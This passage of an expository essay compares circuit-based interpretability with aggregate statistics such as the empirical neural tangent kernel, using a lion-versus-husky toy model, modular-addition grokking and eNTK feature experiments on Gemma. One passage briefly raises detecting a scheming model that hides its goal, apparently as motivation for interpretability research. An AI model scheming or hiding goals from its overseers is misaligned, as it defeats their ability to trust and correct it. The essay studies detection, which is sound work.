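# Can alignment-relevant properties of neural networks be read from aggregate kernel statistics instead of circuits?

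## Circuits, kernels and what it means to read a property from a network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. It matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because two networks can behave the same in testing but differently afterwards, and the cause of that difference must be inside the networks. To look for it, researchers can either trace the parts of a network that compute a given behavior, or compute a summary of the whole network, as a matrix or a list of numbers, and check whether the difference shows up there.

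Suppose two image classifiers are trained to tell lions from huskies, using photographs in which nearly every lion stands on grass and nearly every husky stands in snow. Both classify 95% of the test photographs correctly, but one responds to the animal's shape and the other to the background, so the second will label a lion in snow a husky. Test accuracy cannot distinguish them because the test photographs come from the same collection, and almost none show an animal against the other's usual background. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), a post from an alignment training program, proposed looking inside the network to check whether it treats a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion on grass. This check concerns similarity between inputs and does not require knowing which parts of the network do what.

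A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts; a large language model has billions of them. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes when processing an input, so they change with each input while the weights stay fixed. A *gradient* lists, for one input, how much the output would change if each weight were changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and most whole-network summaries are also computed from them.

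### Finding a circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose nodes and edges jointly produce some behavior. The nodes are components, such as the attention heads that move information between words in a language model or the MLP blocks that transform information at a single word. The edges carry information from one component to the next.

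The oldest way to find one is ablation: set a component's activation to zero, or to its average, and watch what breaks. Activation patching is more careful. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, say a lion on grass and the same lion pasted onto snow, and copies the activations of some components $S$ from one run into the other. The effect of those components on input $x$ is

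$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ stands for the copied activations and $M$ is a score such as the gap between the lion output and the husky output. If patching a handful of components moves the score a lot, they carry the information that differs between the two photographs.

Doing this for every connection takes time. An algorithm called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) walks backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time and deletes the edges that hardly matter, which costs a separate run of the network per edge. Edge attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate,

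$$s_{e}(x) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\cdot\left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

and gets every edge at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate can go wrong where components interact nonlinearly.

Researchers then verify the circuit. It is *necessary* if removing it destroys the behavior and *sufficient* if it reproduces the behavior when everything outside it receives corrupted activations. According to Barez and colleagues, real circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and sparse at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behavior. Redundancy is part of the problem. When a researcher removes one component, others may compensate, so a component that normally produces the behavior can look unnecessary.

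Labor is therefore now the main expense, rather than compute, at least for short behaviors. Someone has to choose the behavior, write matched pairs of inputs that isolate it, and work out what the surviving nodes do. The best-known language-model circuit of 2022, which picks the right name to complete a sentence, contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. Its discoverers did not try to explain the MLP blocks. Gao's team has since found circuits for behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often simple enough to understand in a day. But the team trains special models for the purpose, in which most weights are zero. PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to interpretability, cites estimates that such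 a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as an ordinary one of equal performance.

### The tangent kernel, by hand

A *kernel* is a function that assigns a similarity score to every pair of inputs. The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, scores two inputs by multiplying their gradients together and summing over the weights:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_{\mu} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_\mu}.$$

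This product matters because it helps determine how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If the network takes a small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its loss $\ell$ on $x'$, its output on $x$ changes by about $-\eta\,\ell'(f(x'))\,K(x,x')$. When $K(x,x')$ is large, what the network learns from one input carries over to the other. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the product as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny weight update, and stresses that its value depends on the chosen data points and the current weights.

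A model with two weights is enough to see it work. Describe each photograph by two numbers: $s$ is $+1$ for a lion's shape and $-1$ for a husky's, and $b$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for snow. Let the model be

$$f = \tfrac12\left(u^2 s + v^2 b\right),$$

where a positive output means "lion". Classifier A has weights $(u,v)=(3,1)$ and classifier B has $(1,3)$. On ordinary photographs $s$ equals $b$, and both classifiers output $+5$ for lions and $-5$ for huskies. On a lion in snow, A outputs $+4$ and B outputs $-4$.

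The gradient is $(us,\ vb)$. For a lion on grass and a lion in snow, in that order, A's gradients are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, while B's are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Multiplying them out gives

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two lions are nearly identical for A but nearly opposite for B. We can therefore identify the background classifier from the kernel without specifying what $u$ and $v$ do.

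Reading the property from a kernel matrix has two problems, both of which also occur in real networks. The first is that the matrix's spectrum may not be enough to identify the property. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, its *eigenvalue* is the stretching factor, and the *spectrum* is the list of eigenvalues. Both matrices above have the spectrum 18 and 2. They differ in whether the eigenvector with eigenvalue 18 gives the two lions the same sign or opposite signs, so the spectrum alone cannot distinguish A from B. The second problem is that the result depends on the choice of data. On a lion on grass and a husky in snow, both classifiers produce exactly the same matrix, with 10 on the diagonal and $-10$ off it. The kernel can distinguish them only if the data include at least one photograph that breaks the link between animal and background.

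In larger networks, the kernel and the gradients used to compute it can become too large to store. For a network with $O$ outputs, the full kernel on $N$ inputs takes on the order of $(NO)^2$ memory and up to $(NO)^3$ computation (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*). The gradients need even more memory. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that storing them for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin instead uses Lanczos iteration, an old numerical method that finds the top $k$ eigenvectors from $2k$ products of the kernel with a vector, without storing the kernel or the gradients in full.

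### Curvature, similarity scores and weight spectra

Now stack the gradients into a matrix $J$ with one row per input and one column per weight. The kernel is $JJ^\top$: it sums over weights and leaves a table of inputs against inputs. Summing over inputs instead gives $J^\top J$, a table of weights against weights, and this is (up to details) the curvature of the loss. For squared error $L=\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the *Hessian*, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is

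$$H = J^\top J + \sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla^2 f(x_i),$$

and the last term vanishes once the network fits its data. A large eigenvalue of $H$ marks a direction in which moving the weights quickly raises the loss. The *Fisher matrix*, $F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p(y|x)\,\nabla\log p(y|x)^\top\right]$, measures how fast the network's predicted probabilities change with the weights. For squared error with unit noise it equals $J^\top J/N$.

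Because they come from the same $J$, the kernel and $J^\top J$ always share their nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying an eigenvector of the kernel by $J^\top$ turns a pattern over inputs into a direction in weight space. They are still not interchangeable as readings. On ordinary photographs alone, where the kernels of A and B coincide, the two curvature matrices differ:

$$J_A^\top J_A=\begin{pmatrix}18&6\\6&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_B^\top J_B=\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\6&18\end{pmatrix}.$$

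A is most sensitive to $u$ and B is most sensitive to $v$. But to conclude that B relies on the background, we have to know that $v$ handles the background. That is easy to see in the two-weight model, but in a real network, finding out which weights handle the background is itself circuit analysis.

Representation similarity scores use activations instead of gradients. The most common, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), takes two networks, or two layers, and records their activations on the same $n$ inputs in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

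$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals the cosine between the two tables of input similarities, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves it unchanged, which is what makes networks of different sizes comparable. It is a comparison, though, so a single network has no CKA, and a low score does not reveal what the difference consists of.

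The weight spectrum is the only one of these statistics that needs no data. For one layer with weight matrix $W$, it is the distribution of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values of $W$. For a large random matrix, these eigenvalues fill a band with a sharp edge. Training tends to pull some of them out into a long tail, which researchers often fit with a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ summarizes a layer of perhaps millions of weights in one number, which is smaller for heavier tails.

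Such a compression loses more information the more the eigenvectors matter, and an experiment on a small network suggests that they can matter a lot. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) compares $W^\top W$ for the first layer with a matrix that records which inputs the network's output is sensitive to. On a task that involved only five of the input coordinates, the two had a correlation of 0.93 after training. The sensitivity matrix has a covariance of gradients as its middle factor. Replacing that factor with one that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors reduced the correlation to 0.53.

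### The infinite-width limit and the missing features

Kernels stand out among these statistics because a theorem shows that, in the limit of wide layers, the kernel and the training data determine the function a network learns. During training with very small steps on squared error, the outputs on the training set obey $\dot f = -K(f-y)$. If $K$ stays constant, the error along each eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. As the layers grow wider, with the usual scaling of the weights, $K$ approaches a value that depends only on the architecture and stays fixed throughout training. The trained network then computes $f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, which is regression with a fixed kernel.

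When the training data are consistent with following either the animal or the background, the kernel here determines which one the network follows, and we can calculate which before training starts. This kind of prediction would be very useful for alignment. The two-weight model is a small example. Training on ordinary photographs multiplies $u$ and $v$ by the same factor at every step, so whichever was larger at initialization stays larger.

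*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that networks in the infinite-width limit don't learn features. The output of a layer of $N$ neurons is a sum of many small contributions, and its gradient with respect to each neuron has size about $N^{-1/2}$. A training step that moves the output by a fixed amount therefore moves each neuron by about $N^{-1/2}$, which goes to zero as the layer widens. This means training can't turn a neuron into a curve detector or a car detector. Any such detector would have to be there at random initialization, which is extremely unlikely for anything complicated. Transfer learning, where training on one task helps with another, also almost disappears.

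A commenter replied that features need not be single neurons, and that certain combinations of neurons could still change. The post's author agreed that a few could, those along the output's own gradient, but pointed out that the kernel stays fixed regardless. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) raises the related possibility that a hidden layer shifts in aggregate while every unit in it converges to its starting value. As evidence that the limit misdescribes practice, the post's author cited a comparison between ordinary training and regression with the network's own kernel. The kernel version lost more accuracy on harder tasks, with drops of 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on small photographs of objects and 18% on a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

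This criticism of the fixed kernel seems right, and more recent work mostly takes it for granted. Kernels may still be useful for networks that learn features. Large width alone does not prevent feature learning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an alternative limit in which features do change, where the output of a layer of width $H$ shrinks as $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt{H}$. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, and the direction of change is informative. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) collects findings that gradients concentrate along directions relevant to the task and that the leading eigenvectors become more aligned with the target labels. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that training with large step sizes strengthens this alignment, with a theoretical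 account for two-layer linear networks. Much of the change may come early. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) cites work that found that the kernel changes rapidly at first and little afterwards.

The two-weight model does this too. If its training set includes enough lions in snow and huskies on grass, $v$ shrinks toward zero, so the kernel ends up comparing photographs by shape alone. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) concludes more generally that we should keep the kernel theory but use the finite network's own kernel, which depends on time and data.

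Once the kernel moves, however, the regression formula no longer follows from the theorem, and nothing guarantees that the kernel at the end of training describes the function the network has learned. Lin says that the networks she studies lie outside the regime where the theory holds, and she calls her hypothesis a theoretically motivated empirical conjecture. I think that description is fair for every aggregate statistic here, because we can use the mathematics to choose what to measure, but only experiments can show whether the measurement means anything.

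### Why some researchers want aggregates and others want circuits

Principles of Intelligence, the organization that runs PIRAMID, argued in July 2026 that the exact state of a trained network is too irregular to reason about directly, and that a benchmark score is too coarse to show its structure. Its theory team therefore treats aggregate statistical measures as "the correct level of abstraction". It compares them to pressure and temperature, which are useful in physics because they ignore individual molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend a similar program, which they call "learning mechanics". They see it as the physics of deep learning and the study of circuits as its biology, and expect the two to support each other. Part of their argument concerns safety, since governments will probably have to regulate AI and it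 is hard to regulate something nobody can describe.

Aggregate statistics also have practical advantages, mainly that they save human time. Nobody has to label components or guess in advance which behavior to look for. Researchers can also compute them repeatedly during training, and PIRAMID aims to use kernel measurements as an early warning of sudden changes in what a network has learned. Aggregates don't always save computation, though. A weight spectrum or a CKA score takes little computation, but finding a kernel's top eigenvectors can take more than attribution patching does.

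Gao argues for circuits because behavior alone cannot settle some questions, such as whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative). Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger after relying for a long time on print statements. A circuit is also a specific causal hypothesis that an experiment can refute. Kernels are weaker on this point, and *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* found no clear way to express "is this network deceptive?" in terms of kernel eigenvectors. The eigenvectors in that paper were sine waves from a fixed kernel on one-dimensional inputs, so a trained kernel may well do better, but someone would still have to work out what each eigenvector means.

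Averaging can also hide the rare behaviors that often matter for alignment. Simon and colleagues describe their field as favoring accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. A behavior that appears on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to a sum over a typical dataset, however important it is.

The two positions overlap. Principles of Intelligence also insists that an explanation must track the mechanism a model uses, not just correlate with its behavior, which is close to what Gao asks for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) takes neither side. DeepMind's interpretability team, disappointed with progress on complete reverse-engineering, now starts with the simplest method that might work and judges every method by results on a concrete task.

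### What a reading has to show

The weakest evidence that a statistic reveals whether a network relies on the background is **correlation**. Across many networks whose reliance on the background is already known, the statistic is higher for those that use this shortcut. This evidence is useful, but such a correlation can easily arise by accident. For example, longer training might change both the statistic and the reliance on the background without any closer connection between them.

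**Prediction** further requires the researcher to compute the statistic, set any threshold, and state what the statistic implies before observing the behavior, whether on a new kind of input or at a later stage of training.

With **intervention**, the researcher changes the network in the way the statistic indicates and checks whether the behavior changes. In classifier B, for example, the two lions differ on the top eigenvector of the kernel evaluated on that pair, and multiplying this eigenvector by $J^\top$ gives a direction that involves only $v$. Setting $v$ to zero changes B's output on the lion in snow from $-4$ to $+\tfrac12$, which is the right answer. In a real network, the researcher should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, a control that Barez and colleagues also recommend for circuits. PIRAMID has run such a test on a network that does modular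 addition. A power-law exponent or a CKA score does not come with a direction to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to train the network to raise or lower the score. A failed intervention does not rule out a statistic, since even a correctly identified mechanism does not always give control over the behavior.

It also matters whether the statistic beats a simple behavioral baseline. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the ongoing problems in interpretability research. In an example from Google DeepMind, the team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into readable features, to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

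The two-weight model does poorly by this standard. Its kernel could expose classifier B only with a photograph of a lion in snow, and anyone who has that photograph can run B on it and see the answer "husky". An aggregate is worth computing only if it works when this direct test isn't possible, because nobody knows which input to try, the labels are unavailable, or the behavior has not appeared yet.

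## Modular addition and grammar features: the tangent kernel against known answers

The cleanest way to check whether a kernel's eigenvectors reveal what a network has learned is to compute them for a network that researchers already understand, usually one that does modular addition. This network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p=12$, for example, the answer to $9+5$ is 2. There are only $p^2$ input pairs, so researchers can train the network on some and test it on all the others.

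The task is also the best-known example of grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for $p=113$. The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on the rest. Its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). For most of that time, one could not tell from training accuracy whether the network had merely memorized the answers.

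### The circuit

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the fully trained network adds. Its embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector, places the numbers on circles. The embedding represents $a$ by the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence $0,1,\dots,p-1$ winds around the circle. These waves are the *Fourier features* of $a$, and $b$ has its own.

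The attention and MLP layers then multiply features of $a$ by features of $b$ and combine the products. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, they use the identities

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

The results depend on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, so they are called *sum modes*. The last layer uses the same kind of identity to give each candidate answer $c$ a score, or *logit*, that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies in use.

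Each of these cosines equals 1 at the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because with $p=113$ some wrong answer always scores 0.998. But which wrong answers score this high depends on the frequency, so when the network adds several cosines, they add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. For $p=7$ with all three available frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores exactly $-\tfrac12$.

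Few circuits pass tests of sufficiency and necessity as well as the one in the network for $p=113$. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Deleting all other frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%, while deleting any one of the five raised it considerably. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry these sines and cosines from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

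### Progress measures from the finished circuit

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they used two measures to trace when it had formed during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed. A memorized solution spreads over all frequencies, so removing five barely affects it, and excluded loss stays low until the network starts to depend on the circuit.

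For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized, and excluded loss fell with training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights) removed what was left of the memorized solution. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore ended a gradual process that had begun thousands of epochs earlier.

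A kernel statistic should match this standard, a signal that changes well before behavior does and whose meaning ablations support. But finding that signal took a lot of work, and as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The key frequencies differ from run to run, so nobody could have computed restricted loss during the run it describes. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no criterion for predicting when the transition will happen.

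They did track one aggregate that requires no knowledge of the circuit, the sum of squared weights. It fell smoothly while the circuit formed and sharply during the cleanup. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, so the link between shrinking weights and grokking is probably causal, but what the network has learned cannot be inferred from the size of its weights. A related theory has been more useful for prediction. It holds that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and that weight decay favors the more efficient one. Barez and colleagues credit it with predicting "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalize, and experiments then confirmed this.

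### Two blocks of eigenvectors

Lin asked whether the tangent kernel yields the same features without the dissection. Her first network is simpler than a transformer. It has one hidden layer of 512 units and computes

$$f(x) = W^{(2)}\left(W^{(1)}x\right)^2,$$

where $x$ is a list of $2p$ zeros except for a 1 in the position for $a$ and another in the position for $b$. With $p=29$ there are 841 questions, of which 70% served as training data. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve this task perfectly, and ordinary training finds approximately those weights.

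In this network the squaring does the multiplication. If a hidden unit receives $\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)$, its square contains

$$2\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) = \cos(w_k(a+b)) + \cos(w_k(a-b)).$$

The unit produces the sum mode that the task requires, but also a useless *difference mode* in $a-b$, which the output layer has to cancel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a closely related network does this. After training, each unit has one frequency and one phase (the shift of its wave), and its output wave has twice the phase of its input wave. Units with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. The unwanted terms therefore point in all directions and average out, while the useful terms have the same phase and add up.

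The squaring also makes the known answer unusually exact. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies networks with the more common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and finds that their input weights look more like square waves than sine waves. Among networks built by hand, square waves were also more accurate with ReLU, whereas pure sinusoids were more accurate with squaring. However, He and colleagues found nearly perfect cosines in their ReLU networks, so the form of the features may depend on details of the setup.

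The features come in four families, one each for $a$, $b$, the sums and the differences. For $p=29$, each family has 28 members, a sine and a cosine for each of the 14 distinct frequencies. Lin computed the kernel of the trained network and found two sharp drops in its spectrum, each at the end of a block of 56 eigenvectors, which is the size of two families.

To check whether the blocks contain these families, she summed the squared inner products between a block's eigenvectors and a family's members. The sum is 28 if the block contains the whole family. One block scored 27.54 with the single-number features and 0.13 with the sum modes. The other scored 26.53 with the sum modes and 0.27 with the single-number features, and it also contained the difference modes. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the $56\times 28/841 = 1.86$ expected by chance.

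These high overlaps are weaker evidence for Fourier features than they seem. The 28 sines and cosines of $a$ can be combined into any function of $a$ that averages to zero, so an overlap of 27.54 shows that the block consists of functions of one number at a time, but doesn't show their shape. The sum modes likewise span all zero-average functions of the correct answer, the remainder of $a+b$. A kernel that aligns with them therefore aligns with the labels, and Lin notes that earlier work had already found this in trained kernels. The difference modes are better evidence about the mechanism, because the correct answer does not depend on $a-b$ and these modes appear because the network multiplies by squaring.

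Lin also tracked the overlap with the sum modes during training. It started low and rose smoothly, with the fastest rise around epoch 75, when test accuracy began to jump from 0% to 100%. The jump was complete by about epoch 100. Some of the rise in overlap came before the change in behavior, but the steepest part came as that change began. The overlap is therefore a weaker early warning than restricted loss, which had been falling for much of the plateau. Measuring the overlap also requires the correct answers to the test questions, and anyone who has those can measure test loss directly. Lin does not compare the overlap with test loss.

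### What is there before training

The block of single-number features is present at initialization, before the network has seen any labels. Lin traces it to the formula for the kernel. The part that comes from the first layer's weights is

$$K^{(1)}_{ij}(x,x') = 4\,(x\cdot x')\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ki}W^{(2)}_{kj}\,(W^{(1)}x)_k\,(W^{(1)}x')_k.$$

The factor $x\cdot x'$ is the number of positions where the two questions have the same input number. It is 2 for identical questions, 1 if only $a$ or only $b$ matches, and 0 otherwise. Most entries of the kernel are therefore zero, and shifting all values of $a$ or all values of $b$ around the circle leaves the pattern unchanged. Fourier waves are eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry.

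We can also show why there are 56 of them. For random weights, the sum over $k$ is proportional to $x\cdot x'$ on average, so the kernel is roughly proportional to $(x\cdot x')^2$. The matrix with entries $(x\cdot x')^2$ multiplies any zero-average function of $a$ alone, or of $b$ alone, by $p+2=31$, and there are $28+28=56$ independent functions like this. It multiplies the 784 patterns that depend on both numbers jointly by only 2. Apart from one constant pattern, the spectrum at initialization is therefore a block of 56 large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop.

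This calculation does not involve addition, so the same block would appear if the task were multiplication or the labels were random. Lin suggests that the block could perhaps have been used to predict the network's Fourier features at initialization, but the prediction would be rather weak because all 14 frequencies have the same eigenvalue in this approximation, so the block does not rank them. According to He and colleagues, a unit's final frequency depends on its random starting weights, because the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the best-aligned phase grows fastest. Using a kernel as evidence of learning requires computing it at initialization as well and counting only what changed.

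### A transformer that uses few frequencies

A transformer trained on the same task is a harder test, because it uses only a few frequencies and these vary with the random seed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trace this difference to the embedding. Networks with one hidden layer that receive the raw positions of $a$ and $b$ learn all the available frequencies. With a trainable embedding or additional layers, they learn only a handful, and that number grows with the logarithm of $p$. A kernel that picks out two of the 14 frequencies therefore reflects something about the particular network that the data and labels don't determine.

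Lin trained a one-layer transformer with $p=29$ on half of the questions. In the run she describes in most detail, the transformer's key frequencies were 1 and 12. The gradients differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so she computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix. With two key frequencies, each family has four features, so a perfect overlap is 4.

In the attention layer, the top five eigenvectors had an overlap of 3.86 with the features $\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k a)+\sin(w_k b)$, which simply add the vectors for $a$ and $b$. The overlap was 3.89 at the MLP's input matrix. At the MLP's output matrix, the top five still matched these vector sums, but the next four matched the sum modes, with an overlap of 3.94. The order was reversed in the final layer, where the sum modes came first with an overlap of 3.97. Random vectors had overlaps between 0.10 and 0.16. The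 extra fifth eigenvector is probably a constant pattern. This sequence roughly locates the addition inside the MLP.

Lin repeated the experiment with four more seeds, stopping each run after 4,000 epochs whether or not it had finished grokking. In the final layer, the overlap with the sum modes followed test accuracy:

| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | Overlap with sum modes | Share of maximum |
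|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 55% |

Four runs are too few to establish a relationship, and the run with perfect accuracy also had the fewest frequencies. Still, the table weakly suggests that the statistic measures how complete the circuit is, as well as whether it exists.

There is reason to doubt that the method's success comes from the kernel itself. Lin derives formulas for the kernels of the last layers. For the final weight matrix, the kernel is exactly the table of inner products between the network's last activations on every pair of questions, so the gradients add no information. For the MLP's output matrix, the kernel is the same kind of table for the MLP's hidden activations, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the question. In these layers, the method is nearly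 identical to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the directions in which activations vary most. A test of whether gradients help has to use layers deeper inside a larger network.

### Grammar features in a language model

For that test Lin used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google with 18 layers. She chose 1,024 passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each of eight parts of speech, she used 128 passages in which both the real next word and the model's predicted word belonged to that part of speech. An automatic tagger also labeled six finer properties of the predicted word, such as past tense or plural. Lin then checked whether any of the kernel's top eigenvectors separated passages with a given feature from those without it.

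The kernel of this model is far too large to write down. The vocabulary has 262,144 tokens and each is a separate output, so 1,024 passages give a matrix with 268 million rows. Lin first reduces its size. The model obtains its outputs by multiplying its last hidden vector, which has only 640 entries, by a fixed matrix $U$. The gradients of the outputs are therefore $U$ times the gradients of the hidden vector. Let $K_r$ be the kernel built from the hidden vector's gradients, and let $S$ be a matrix with a copy of $U^\top U$ for each passage along its diagonal. Then

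$$\tilde K = S^{1/2}K_r\,S^{1/2}$$

has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full kernel, and a simple formula converts its eigenvectors. It has 655,360 rows.

That is still too many to store, which is why Lin uses Lanczos iteration. With $J$ again the matrix of gradients, each product of the kernel with a vector splits into two steps:

$$Kv = J\left(J^\top v\right).$$

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for training, can multiply the kernel by a vector $v$ without forming $J$. A backward pass through the network computes $J^\top v$, and a forward pass multiplies the result by $J$. Both passes can process the text passages in small batches. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the kernel, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Multiplication amplifies the directions with large eigenvalues, so combinations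 of a few dozen vectors approximate the top eigenvectors well. The eigenvectors of a small matrix give these combinations. Lin used 50 products per layer to find the top 25 directions.

She did this for the MLP output matrix in each of the 18 layers and converted every eigenvector to one score per passage. As a baseline, she took the top 25 PCA directions of the activations at each layer. For each grammar feature, she selected the best direction on half of the passages and evaluated it on the other half. She measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the feature scores higher than a random passage without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

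The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of 14 features. It scored 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns, 0.968 against 0.934 for verbs, and 0.799 against 0.718 for plural number, which was the largest gap. PCA did better only on third person, by 0.859 to 0.841. On average the kernel was ahead by about 0.03. With three other random selections of passages, it did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features. The kernel did better on third person in two of the four selections, so that feature is probably not a special case.

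The advantage is small but fairly consistent, which suggests that gradients contain information that the largest variations in the activations don't contain. But PCA is a weak baseline. It doesn't take into account what the model does with its activations, while the kernel consists of gradients of the outputs, and the grammar features are properties of the word that the model is about to output. Lin did not compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders because 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one. She reasonably considers the ability to work with so little data an advantage of her method. But a much easier way to identify these particular features is to run the model and tag the word it predicts, which is how she obtained the labels.

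### Recognizing a feature and using it

In all three experiments, the comparison began with a list of features. This matters most for modular addition, where the eigenvectors within a block have nearly equal eigenvalues. Any rotation of them would serve equally well, so an individual eigenvector is usually an arbitrary mixture of waves. Someone who had never thought of Fourier features would see two blocks of 56 important directions each and would have to guess which families of functions to compare them with. The experiment took the Fourier features from Gromov's and Nanda's analyses.

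In the language model, one can partly avoid this problem by reading the passages that score highest on an eigenvector and describing what they have in common. For one direction in layer 16, all of the top 20 passages continue with a verb in its base form, after phrases like "started to" or "didn't". For a direction in layer 15, 19 of the top 20 continue with a common noun. Lin chose these examples because they were especially easy to interpret, and she does not estimate how many other directions are as easy. A person could find such features without a list, but would have to do some of the manual labeling that aggregates were supposed to avoid.

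Lin also says that her results are correlational. She did not remove or alter any of the directions, so the study does not show that the model's behavior depends on them. PIRAMID's intervention addresses this for a toy modular addition network, but no one has run such a test on the grammar directions in Gemma. The kernel evidence is weaker than the evidence from Nanda's ablations, where removing ten directions broke the network and removing almost everything else improved it.

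### The clock and the pizza

The answer key has itself been in dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that transformers can do modular addition in two different ways. The *clock* is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ by multiplying their features. The *pizza* takes the average of the two vectors, which is a point inside the circle, and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. For a single frequency, the logits are

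$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

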